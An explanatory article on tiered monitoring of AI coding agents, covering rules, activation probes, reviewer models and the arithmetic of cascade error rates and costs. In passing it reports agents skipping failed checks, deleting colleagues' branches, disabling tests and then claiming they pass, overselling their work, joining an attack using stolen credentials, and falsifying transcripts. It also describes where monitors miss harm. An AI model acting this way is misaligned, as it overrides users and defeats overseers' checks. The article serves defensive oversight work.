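# Cascades of cheap and expensive monitors for overseeing AI agents

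## What is a cascade of monitors, and why not use the best monitor on everything?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files and fetches web pages, using the results to choose its next step, often with nobody watching. Each step is called an *action*. A *monitor* is anything that examines an agent's actions and scores or judges them, such as a fixed rule, a small classifier, another language model or a person reading a log. Some monitors cost many orders of magnitude more than others, so a *cascade* of monitors runs a cheap check on every action to settle the easy cases and sends only the rest to more expensive checks.

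### One coding session

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a date library, get the tests passing and clean up old branches (separate lines of work where programmers keep unfinished changes). The agent reads a dozen files, searches for every use of the library, edits four files and runs the tests. Two tests fail, so it edits the code again and they pass. Then it lists the branches on the team's shared server and issues one command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. The developer may have meant only the branches on her own laptop, and some of those on the server belong to colleagues.

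The session is invented, but its last step resembles a real incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted branches after a vague request to tidy up, and another that met a failed check before a deployment and reran the command with a flag that skips the check. Such cases are hard to handle because the command itself is ordinary. Programmers delete branches every day, so a rule against it would have stopped this agent but also a great deal of legitimate housekeeping. A monitor that weighs the command against the developer's request has some chance of telling the two apart, but it costs much more to run.

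In a cascade, a rule might clear the file reads and searches, since they change nothing. A small, fast model scores the edits and test runs and clears those too. The deletion gets a high score, so it goes to a larger model, which reasons about what the developer asked for and then either blocks the command or asks her about it. Each level of checking is a *tier*, and passing a case from one tier to the next is *escalation*. The score at which a tier clears, blocks or escalates a case is a *threshold*.

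*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version of a cascade. A cheap monitor gives each case a score. Cases below a lower threshold are cleared, cases above an upper threshold are flagged, and the expensive monitor decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds closer together saves money because fewer cases go to the expensive monitor. The paper's cascade screened users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not agents' actions, but the same definition applies to both.

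### What the best monitor costs

The alternative is to skip the cheap tiers and have the strongest available monitor check every action. That may well be the right choice for a developer running a single agent that can reach a production database, but it becomes harder to justify as the number of actions grows.

One reason not to use the best monitor on everything is money. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a model about as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of running it. The increase can be larger. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested monitors on agents that sometimes exceeded their authorization. The monitor that needed the least compute was a small classifier that reads the agent's internal state. It used about a hundred-millionth as much compute as the agent and a billionth as much as a language model that reads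 the agent's written reasoning, so the language model used roughly ten times as much as the agent. A monitor can use more compute than the agent because it has to read the history of the task and the agent's reasoning, even when the step it is checking is one short command.

Running the best monitor on every action also adds delay. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of real coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them, and found that the median turn with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts about 20 seconds. A turn runs from the user's prompt to the end of the agent's response and often contains several actions. If a monitor took even ten seconds to clear each action, the user would spend most of such a turn waiting for the monitor. Reviewing actions after they have run avoids the delay, but is too late to prevent damage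 such as deleted branches.

Prices and speeds change quickly, but even if both problems went away, a third would remain that has nothing to do with computing.

### Rare harm and false alarms

A monitor's *recall* is the share of harmful actions that it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags. *Prevalence* is the share of all actions that are harmful, and *precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. Recall and the false positive rate depend on the monitor, its threshold and the kind of traffic. Precision also depends on prevalence, which makes it easy to misjudge.

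A hypothetical company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful actions and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are genuine, so precision is 0.9%. If a person needs five minutes to review each flag, the company needs about 840 hours of review a day, or about 105 people working eight-hour shifts and spending 99% of their time on harmless actions. Few companies have that many reviewers to spare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) assumes that reviewers in large software organizations were scarce even before agents began adding to the queue.

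The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

When harm is rare, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift the company's precision only from 0.9% to 1%. So a better monitor helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms. For half the flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000.

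The same problem arises in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching most intrusions. He also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

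*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures how well detectors identify AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen ordinary run about 88% of the time. Benchmarks usually report AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence. When the detector's threshold was set to catch about 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the calculated precision drops to 0.4%. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as prevalence, because several detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than plainly benign ones. Precision measured on easy harmless cases is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace full of difficult ones.

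The company's monitor is still useful. It has cut a million actions to about ten thousand while keeping 90 of the 100 harmful ones, and ten thousand is few enough for a slow, careful model to examine. The company already has a cascade, with a model as its first tier and people as its second, but it is badly proportioned. A tier in between could clear most of the 9,999 false alarms before a person sees them. How many harmful actions that tier would also clear depends on how the errors of the tiers combine. Kramár and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from a cheap classifier backed by a large model than from the large model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide margins of error.

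The 10 harmful actions that the first tier missed never reach the later tiers, however good those tiers are. This is the main argument for putting the best monitor on everything. Because later tiers can correct the first tier's false alarms but not its misses, designers usually set the first tier to flag generously.

### How often agents misbehave in real use

How realistic is one harmful action in 10,000? Most studies of misbehaving agents use staged scenarios, which show what an agent can do but not how often it does it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the AI research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 5,000 came from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

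The study counted two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means the agent weakens a check or review without the user's permission, for instance by disabling a test. "Overselling" means it makes its work sound more complete or better verified than the record supports. A language model judged each transcript against a detailed written rubric. Whenever it rated a session severe, a second model argued the opposite case. A session counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production.

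Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The study's headline figure of "around 2%" for each behaviour applies only to these sessions. In Transluce's own traffic the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, which brings the rate across all 8,600 sessions to about 1.1% for each. When milder cases are included, the SWE-chat rates rise to 14.7% for monitor evasion and 34.7% for overselling.

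A single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit code review rules that agents could break. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would be closer to 1%. But many sessions involve no check that an agent could evade, so they count as clean by default. How often this sort of harm occurs seems to depend on the workplace as much as on the agent, so a company that wants to know its own rate will have to measure it.

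The true rates may also be higher. The judge saw only the transcript, and Transluce reports that omissions, such as never launching a required review, were harder to spot than active misconduct. Baumann and colleagues note that SWE-chat misses sessions whose output the user threw away entirely, which probably include some of the worst.

### Sessions and actions

All of these rates are per session, but a monitor that checks actions needs a rate per action, which is much lower because each session contains many actions. SWE-chat now holds almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million actions, or about 110 actions per session. If each session with severe evasion contains one harmful action, then 1.9% of sessions is about one action in 5,800. With five harmful actions in each, it would be about one in 1,200. This conversion is rough, since Transluce studied an earlier and smaller sample, and bad sessions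 may well run longer than average. Still, it suggests that the invented company's rate of one in 10,000 is a plausible order of magnitude for traffic like SWE-chat's, and perhaps a little low, though it would be too high for traffic like Transluce's own.

The same conversion applies to false alarms. If its errors are independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions will raise at least one false alarm in about two thirds of harmless 110-action sessions (1 − 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.67). To reduce that share to 1%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.009% per action. In practice the errors probably cluster in unusual sessions, which would lower the share of sessions with false alarms. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action, per session or per some other unit. In Axelsson's example, the million daily records make up only 100,000 events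 of ten records each, so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 yields ten false alarms a day if the detector judges records and one if it judges events.

Some harm cannot be measured as a rate per action. For example, an agent may report that all tests pass when it never ran them. Every command in the session may be harmless, and only a monitor that reads the whole session can detect that the final message is false.

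### Where the idea comes from, and what it is not

The standard reference for cascades, *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), describes a detector that finds faces in photographs. The detector had to search a huge number of small image regions, almost none of which contained a face. Its first test compared the brightness of a few rectangles, took about 60 processor instructions, and could be set to keep every face in a validation set while rejecting 60% of the other regions. Each region that passed went on to slightly more complex tests until it failed one and was rejected, or passed them all and counted as a face. The full detector had 38 stages and over 6,000 features, but on a test set with 507 faces among 75 million regions, it evaluated only about 10 features per region on average.

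A cascade differs from an ensemble, in which several monitors examine every case and the system combines their verdicts. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) lists the two as separate techniques for overseeing coding agents. It reports that ensembles gave clear improvements in early tests, and that more elaborate schemes, such as debates between monitors, did no better. Ensembles are therefore a serious option, but the operator has to pay to run every monitor on every action. One compromise is to use an ensemble as the last tier of a cascade, which few cases reach.

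Cascading also differs from routing. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), which deals with models that answer questions, describes a router as picking one model for each query and a cascade as trying a sequence of models until an answer is good enough. A router for monitors might send database commands to one specialist and web requests to another. It chooses before any monitor has evaluated the action, and only one monitor evaluates each action. A cascade escalates based on the cheaper monitor's evaluation. The two can also be combined. Apollo Research suggests using one broad monitor to look for many kinds of misconduct, followed by a specialist for whichever kind it flags.

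## What can each kind of check see, and what does it cost?

The time and compute a check needs depend largely on how much text it has to process. In the coding session with the deleted branches, a simple rule would need only microseconds to match the text of the command. A monitor that compares the command with the developer's request has to process that request and the session that followed it, usually by running another language model.

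### Static checks

A *static check* is a fixed rule or boundary that works without a model. An allowlist names the commands that an agent may run, a path rule limits the files it may change, and a network rule limits the servers it may contact. A sandbox is a closed environment that makes some actions impossible. For example, an agent in a sandbox with no network connection can't upload a file, whatever command it runs. Several production coding agents already include rule engines that don't call a model, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

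The simplest rules match the text of a command, which is a poor guide to what the command will do. A command that starts a Python script shows almost nothing about what the script does, and the same command can be harmless once and harmful a minute later. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to keep an inventory file private but lets the agent upload status reports to an outside site. The agent uploads a report, overwrites it with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. A rule that matches only the command's text has to treat both uploads alike.

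Tether, a rule engine from Google DeepMind, allows the upload before the copy and blocks the one after it. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any outgoing network request, and records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data. From these calls it traces where data went and updates a sensitivity label on each file, so the report becomes sensitive as soon as the inventory overwrites it. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the network request. Otherwise it discards both.

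This tracking is deliberately cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if it did not. A search through every file in a folder therefore counts as reading any secret files in it, and Tether may then block the agent's later steps. Across 1,590 harmless runs, Tether raised 74 false alarms, 17 of which were caused by reads of sensitive files, including searches like this.

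Rules take very little computation to run. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a comparison of ways to enforce security policies on agents' tools, notes that a language model uses tokens (the words or pieces of words it reads and writes) at every decision, while rules use none once someone has written them. Tracing system calls is slower than matching text, and it noticeably slowed the Tether experiments. The larger burden is the time people spend developing the rules. The Tether policy had 24 rules plus long lists of exemptions, and it still needed separate settings for each task. Sistla and colleagues recall that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux.

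A check also sees only what passes through the point where it sits: a gateway in front of an agent's tools can read the content of each request but misses actions that take another route, while a check in the operating system sees nearly every action but not its content (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026, *guardscope*).

#### What a rule can guarantee

Rules can come with a proof that some things will never happen, which a model's judgment cannot. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a check can enforce if it has to decide before each action runs. The policy must be a *safety property*, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing that comes later can repair it. In symbols, let P be the set of action sequences that the policy allows. Then for every sequence x outside P there must be some number n such that

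x₁x₂…xₙ followed by y is outside P, for every possible continuation y.

Ray uses the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money. "Never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the transfer that takes the total over the cap. A check can keep a running total for each recipient and refuse that transfer. Ray proves that a rule-based check can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the check's memory holds enough to detect the point of violation. Whatever the agent tries, such a check blocks every violation, and it never interferes with an agent that complies.

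A check that runs before each payment cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation would come only after the check has allowed or blocked the payment. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money has already gone. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed.

The proof covers only facts that the rule can establish. The amount and recipient of a transfer are part of the request, so a rule can compare them with a limit. "Never email personal data to anyone off the approved list" depends on whether a text contains personal data, which requires a judge that can make mistakes. An operator can use the judge's answer in a rule, but the rule will then apply any mistakes the judge makes. Tether's proofs likewise assume that its tracing is correct, and its developers had to fix gaps in the tracing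 that early tests found.

Rules can't detect intent for the same reason. *ActGov* (2026) points out that a parameter may be benign when the user supplies it and malicious when the agent takes it from an untrusted email. An account number looks the same in both cases. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in another needed a language model to read their content, so a rule engine could not have handled them. In a typical case, the agent makes a harmful change to a file it has permission to edit, which the operating system can't distinguish from an ordinary edit.

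Rules can also be hard to check for mistakes. A company might want to know whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Ray proves that no procedure can always answer this if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up and that rules can test for zero. A procedure can always answer it if the counters only rise, each rule compares them with fixed limits, and some further restrictions hold. Spending caps and quotas meet these restrictions, so a simple rule language may be enough for much of what companies want from static checks.

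### Activation probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts w and b until the probe separates harmful from harmless examples, and leaves the watched model unchanged. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. To catch agents exceeding their authority, a company would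 need examples of that behavior instead.

#### From token scores to one verdict

The formula gives a score for each token, but the operator needs a verdict on a whole prompt or action. One option is to average the activations over all tokens and score the average. Because w · h + b is linear, this is the same as averaging the tokens' weighted sums before applying the sigmoid. Averaging works badly on long texts because a short harmful passage barely changes the score. Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens, of which 1,990 are harmless with a weighted sum of −4, and ten consecutive tokens are harmful with a weighted sum of +4. The average is −3.96, which gives a score of 0.019, compared with 0.018 without the harmful passage.

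A moving average keeps it visible. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues score each token separately and then update a running value:

averageₜ = α × scoreₜ + (1 − α) × averageₜ₋₁

The running average uses an α of 0.5, and the text's score is the highest value the average reaches. In the example, a harmless token scores 0.018 and a harmful one 0.982. The average stays near 0.018 until the harmful passage begins, then climbs to 0.50, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.92, reaching 0.98 after ten tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would catch the passage at its fourth token and ignore a single stray token with a high score.

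Pooling everything into one average also causes problems in practice. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, hid personal information in long documents. A probe reading one pooled list of activations was right 72% of the time, while two methods that tracked individual positions made no errors on the 100 test documents.

Training a probe to score text as it appears is also difficult because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the opening, since half of the conversations with that opening are labelled harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(z ÷ τ), where z is the token's weighted sum averaged with those of the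 tokens just before it, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Errors on tokens that look harmless then hardly count, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, which is appropriate when one alarm can stop everything that follows.

#### Why probes are nearly free, and what they miss

The watched model already computes its activations to write its next token, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate this for a model with 27 billion parameters, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many as the probe. The watched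 model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent. The moving average adds almost nothing, because the system stores only one number between tokens.

Running many probes at once doesn't have to slow a server much either. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, ran 1,000 compact probes alongside a model and kept 97–98% of its normal throughput. Probes cause little delay because they can score the agent's text as the agent writes it, while a separate classifier has to process the text afterwards, which takes at least one more pass through a model.

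The main obstacle to using a probe is that anyone who uses a model through a provider's interface normally receives text and no activations, so only the provider can run one. A probe's weights also fit the activations of one model, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe.

A probe's score comes without an explanation. Individual activations rarely correspond to anything a person would recognize, so a score of 0.97 gives the next tier little information beyond the number itself. Spanioli and David build their probes from features that people can often name, joined by a few logical operations such as AND and NOT. These rules are short enough to read, but the best ordinary probe in their tests was more accurate.

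A probe is also limited to information that has passed through the watched model. If an agent downloads an installer and runs it without reading it, the agent's activations may reflect what it expects the installer to do, but they cannot reflect the file's contents.

### Reviewer models

A *reviewer model* is a separate language model that judges an agent's actions. Its prompt usually contains a description of what to look for, the user's request, some or all of the session so far, and the action to be judged. The reviewer can therefore compare the action with what the user asked for. It doesn't need access to the agent's activations, so one reviewer can monitor agents from several companies.

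How well a check uses context depends on the model. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which the action and the instruction behind it were the same, word for word. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other from untrusted material the agent had read. A check that saw only the action could do no better than chance. Even with the context, a model with half a billion parameters picked out the unauthorized case only 50% of the time. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 56% of the time, and one with 7 billion did so 97% of the time. The test was narrow, since Ray told the models outright where each instruction came from, but it suggests that some reviewer models are too small to benefit from context.

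#### One token or a page of reasoning

A reviewer uses the least compute when the operator asks it for a single token. The operator ends the prompt by asking whether the material is harmful, then reads off the probability that the model assigns to "harmful" as its next token. The operator can compare this score with a threshold, as with a probe's score. Nearly all of the compute goes to reading the prompt.

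A reviewer can instead write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, for example by listing the suspicious details and looking for an innocent explanation. This mainly adds delay, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time. If the session so far is 20,000 tokens long and the reviewer writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it processes only 2.5% more tokens than it would for a one-token verdict, but at 100 tokens per second the user waits an extra five seconds.

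If the reviewer keeps its earlier reading in memory, a technique known as caching, it has to read only the new action, so reasoning makes up a larger share of the tokens it processes. For a 100-token action, 500 tokens of reasoning increase the total about sixfold. Caching still saves a great deal of reading overall. In a session of 110 actions with 500 tokens each, a reviewer that started from the beginning every time would read about 3 million tokens, compared with 55,000 with caching. Without caching, the number of tokens read grows roughly with the square of the session's length.

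#### A small model trained for the job

A general-purpose model needs long instructions and has a lot of knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a developer can instead train a smaller model only to review. People can supply the training examples, or a stronger model can invent harmful and harmless cases based on a written policy or judge real ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers of four sizes, which they estimated would add 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the watched model's compute. They also tested a design between a probe and a separate model, which reuses almost all of the watched model's computation and retrains only a copy of its last layer. They estimated that this would add about 4%, but that figure is only illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the model.

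Even a small reviewer adds substantial compute costs if it has to read everything. Anthropic's first system of separate classifiers for harmful requests added 23.7% to compute costs, according to its *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, while a later system that starts with a probe adds about 1%. Small reviewers also need retraining when the policy changes, whereas an operator can give a general-purpose model new instructions in an afternoon.

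All of these reviewers depend on what is in the prompt. A reviewer that sees only the command that starts a script cannot determine what the script will do, and Sistla and colleagues found that the language-model monitor they tested missed harm from such scripts. The monitor's verdicts on the same run could also change between attempts. Ray found that untrusted text in the prompt can raise the share of violations that a reviewer misses.

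#### An agent that investigates

A reviewer needs tools to see anything outside its prompt. An investigating agent can open the script, run the tests, search the logs of other sessions and follow up on whatever looks odd. It may take hundreds of steps to judge one case, and it may start other agents to help.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of what a detailed investigation costs. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They gave most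 of the reading to AI agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents, and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

That comes to about $300 per transcript, although the total also included work on the messages and analyses that had to be redone. The hypothetical company with a million actions a day would have about 9,000 sessions of 110 actions. At $300 each, investigating all of them would cost $2.7 million a day. Ordinary sessions are far shorter than the ones METR examined, so the actual cost would be much lower, but the company could still review only a few sessions this way.

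The analysis was unreliable despite its cost. One of METR's analysis agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocuous description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, too many for the team to check thoroughly. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

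### Before the action or after it

A *blocking check* must finish before the action can run, while an *after-the-fact review* happens after the action has run. Choosing between them matters as much as choosing the monitor, because it determines how long the monitor can take and whether it can still prevent harm.

Blocking suits actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an assistant like Ray's receives an emailed invoice for $4,800 from a regular supplier. It has already paid this supplier $3,000 today, and the new total of $7,800 would be under the $10,000 daily cap, so the spending rule clears the payment at once. The payment then goes to a reviewer model, which takes six seconds to compare it with the supplier's earlier invoices. The account number is new and appears only in the email, so the reviewer holds the payment and prompts the user to confirm the number by phone.

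A six-second delay is worthwhile if it might save $4,800. If the assistant makes 20 payments a day, the reviews add two minutes. Running the same check on every step of a 110-action coding session would add 11 minutes, mostly on file reads and small edits that the developer could easily reverse.

A blocking check also affects what the agent does next. An agent may give up or try something else when its action is blocked, so the check's effects are hard to predict from old logs. Ray reran the same 389 tasks with and without a blocking check. The check prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when it was present. In a larger set of runs, it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking can also help an agent do its job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a rule stopped an action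 that would have silently corrupted the data the agent was working on and made the task unrecoverable.

After-the-fact review suits work that someone can still throw away. Suppose a coding agent spends two hours updating a library on its own branch and makes 40 edits. That night, an investigating agent takes 20 minutes to read the session and run the full test suite. It finds that the coding agent disabled a failing test in its twelfth edit and later reported that all tests had passed. The next morning, the developer restores the test and rejects the branch.

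Checking each edit for ten seconds before it ran would have delayed the agent by nearly seven minutes. It would also have missed the misleading report, which came only at the end.

If the developer merges the branch that evening and the code goes straight to customers, a midnight review comes too late to protect them. The merge is therefore a natural place for a blocking check, even when the individual edits don't need one. The review also needs a trustworthy record, ideally one the agent cannot alter. METR estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

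Operators can make some actions reversible. If a server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, a colleague's deleted work can be restored, so a slow review the next day is good enough. Tether goes further by running a command in full on a disposable copy of the file system, which gives the check a record of what the command did before any changes become permanent. This does not work for a payment or an email, which takes effect on someone else's system, so Tether has to hold each outgoing request until the check has finished.

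## How do the errors and costs of the tiers combine?

The hypothetical company with a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, had one automated monitor, and people had to review its 10,089 flags a day. Suppose the company replaces that monitor with two tiers. Tier 1 is a small classifier that costs 1 unit per action. It flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Tier 2 is a reviewer model that costs 50 units per action and examines only the actions tier 1 flags. It upholds the flag on 90% of the harmful actions it receives and on 4% of the harmless ones. The company blocks an action only if both tiers flag it.

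| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 examines | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Tier 2 examines | 95 | 49,995 | 2,504,500 |
| The company blocks | 85.5 | 2,000 | |

The cascade has a recall of 85.5% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. It costs 3.5 units per action, compared with 50 for running tier 2 on every action. The old monitor caught 4.5 more harmful actions a day on average, but raised five times as many false alarms. At five minutes per flag, human review now takes about 174 hours a day, down from 840. Precision has risen from 0.9% to only 4.1%, so about 96% of blocked actions are still harmless.

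### What a cascade costs

Every action pays for tier 1, and the escalated share f also pays for tier 2:

cost per action = c₁ + f × c₂

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formula for f when a second medical test follows only a positive first one. If p is the prevalence, r₁ is tier 1's recall and a₁ is its false positive rate, then

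f = p × r₁ + (1 − p) × a₁

In the example f is 5.009%, and harmful actions account for less than 0.01 of a percentage point of that. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore ignore harmful cases when they estimate costs, and use the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on. Even if prevalence rose a hundredfold, to 1%, f would be 5.9% and the cost would be just under 4 units.

The cost therefore depends mostly on how many false alarms tier 1 raises. Each percentage point of a₁ adds half a unit per action. Making tier 1 free would save 1 unit, no more than cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 3% would save. A somewhat more expensive first tier can easily reduce the total cost if it escalates less.

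With a third tier, the formula becomes

cost per action = c₁ + f₁ × c₂ + f₁ × f₂ × c₃

where f₂ is the share of tier 2's cases that go on to tier 3. Suppose that, before blocking anything, the company has an investigating agent look into the 2,085 actions that both tiers flagged, at 2,000 units each. The agent sees only one action in 480, but it adds 4.2 units to the average cost, more than the other two tiers together.

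### When both tiers must flag an action

If the company blocks only what both tiers flag, the rates multiply:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = a₁ × a₂

Here r₂ and a₂ are tier 2's rates *on the cases it receives*, which may differ a lot from its rates on all traffic. The formulas are exact under this definition and extend to any number of tiers. If the investigating agent upholds 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, recall falls to 77%, false alarms fall to 100 a day, and precision rises to 43%. Small losses of recall also add up across tiers, so ten tiers that each keep 99% of the harmful actions they receive would together keep only 90%.

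Even a perfect tier 2 would leave the company's recall at 95%, because tier 2 never receives the five harmful actions a day that tier 1 clears. Doctors face the same limit when they order a second test only after a positive first one (Fanshawe, Nicholson et al., 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*).

A first tier can also have good average recall and still miss most of one kind of harm. *Escalate or Close* (2026) describes a cascade for spotting attacks among requests to a website. On its own, the second-stage model escalated 99% of one type of attack held out of training. The researchers then added a cheaper first-stage model, which passed on only the 20% of traffic it rated most suspicious. The cascade escalated 79% of the same attacks with one first-stage model and only 19% with another, because the first stage failed to pass on many of them.

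This loss of recall comes from requiring both tiers to agree, not from saving money by running the second tier on fewer actions. Böttcher and colleagues show that two tests given in sequence have the same error rates as two tests given to everyone, provided the results are combined by the same rule. If the company ran both tiers on every action and still blocked only when both flagged it, recall would stay at 85.5% and the cost would rise to 51 units per action. Reversing the order of the tiers wouldn't change the verdicts either, though it would cost slightly more than 50 units per action.

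The rates must also refer to the same unit. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with 847 rules on records of coding agents that at some point went beyond their task. The guardrail flagged 86% of these runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. As the first tier of a cascade that checks single actions, it would often escalate a harmless step, which tier 2 would correctly clear, and the harmful step might never reach tier 2. The 86% recall per run would therefore be far too high to use as r₁.

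### When either tier may block

The company could instead block an action as soon as one tier flags it, and run tier 2 on the actions that tier 1 clears. Fanshawe and colleagues give the medical names for the two designs. Requiring both tests to be positive is "believe the negative", and accepting either is "believe the positive". For the second design, the formulas are

recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × s₂

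false positive rate = a₁ + (1 − a₁) × b₂

where s₂ and b₂ are the shares that tier 2 flags among the harmful and harmless actions that tier 1 has cleared. Suppose tier 2 would catch half of the five harmful actions that tier 1 clears, and would wrongly flag 3,000 of the 949,905 harmless ones. Recall would rise to 97.5%. But the company would have nearly 53,000 false alarms a day, because nothing could now overrule tier 1, and the cost would be 48.5 units per action, because tier 2 would have to examine the 95% of actions that tier 1 cleared.

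When harm is rare, escalating the actions that tier 1 clears means running tier 2 on almost everything. Böttcher and colleagues derive the prevalence at which escalating cleared cases takes as many second tests as escalating flagged ones. With tier 1's error rates, that prevalence is 50%, and below it, escalating the flagged actions takes fewer second tests.

Letting either tier block makes more sense when the first tier is a rule that almost never fires by mistake, such as a spending cap. The rule then adds few false alarms, and the company pays for the reviewer model to get the extra recall. A company can't get the higher recall of this design at the lower cost of the other. In the example, this design has 97.5% recall and costs 48.5 units, while the other has 85.5% recall and costs 3.5 units.

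### A first tier that can be unsure

A first tier with two thresholds, like the one that Kramár and colleagues describe, can also block some actions outright and escalate only those that score between the thresholds. This changes the first design less than one might expect.

Suppose tier 1 blocks the 540 actions with the highest scores, of which 40 are harmful and 500 harmless. If tier 2 had reviewed them, it would have flagged 38 of the harmful actions and 100 of the harmless ones. Blocking them outright therefore raises the number of harmful actions the cascade catches from 85.5 to 87.5, and the number of false alarms from 2,000 to 2,400. It also saves 540 runs of tier 2, which is less than 1% of the total cost. When harm is rare, nearly all the savings come from tier 1 clearing harmless actions so that tier 2 doesn't have to review them. Blocking outright is mainly useful because it is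 immediate and because it prevents tier 2 from overturning tier 1's correct blocks.

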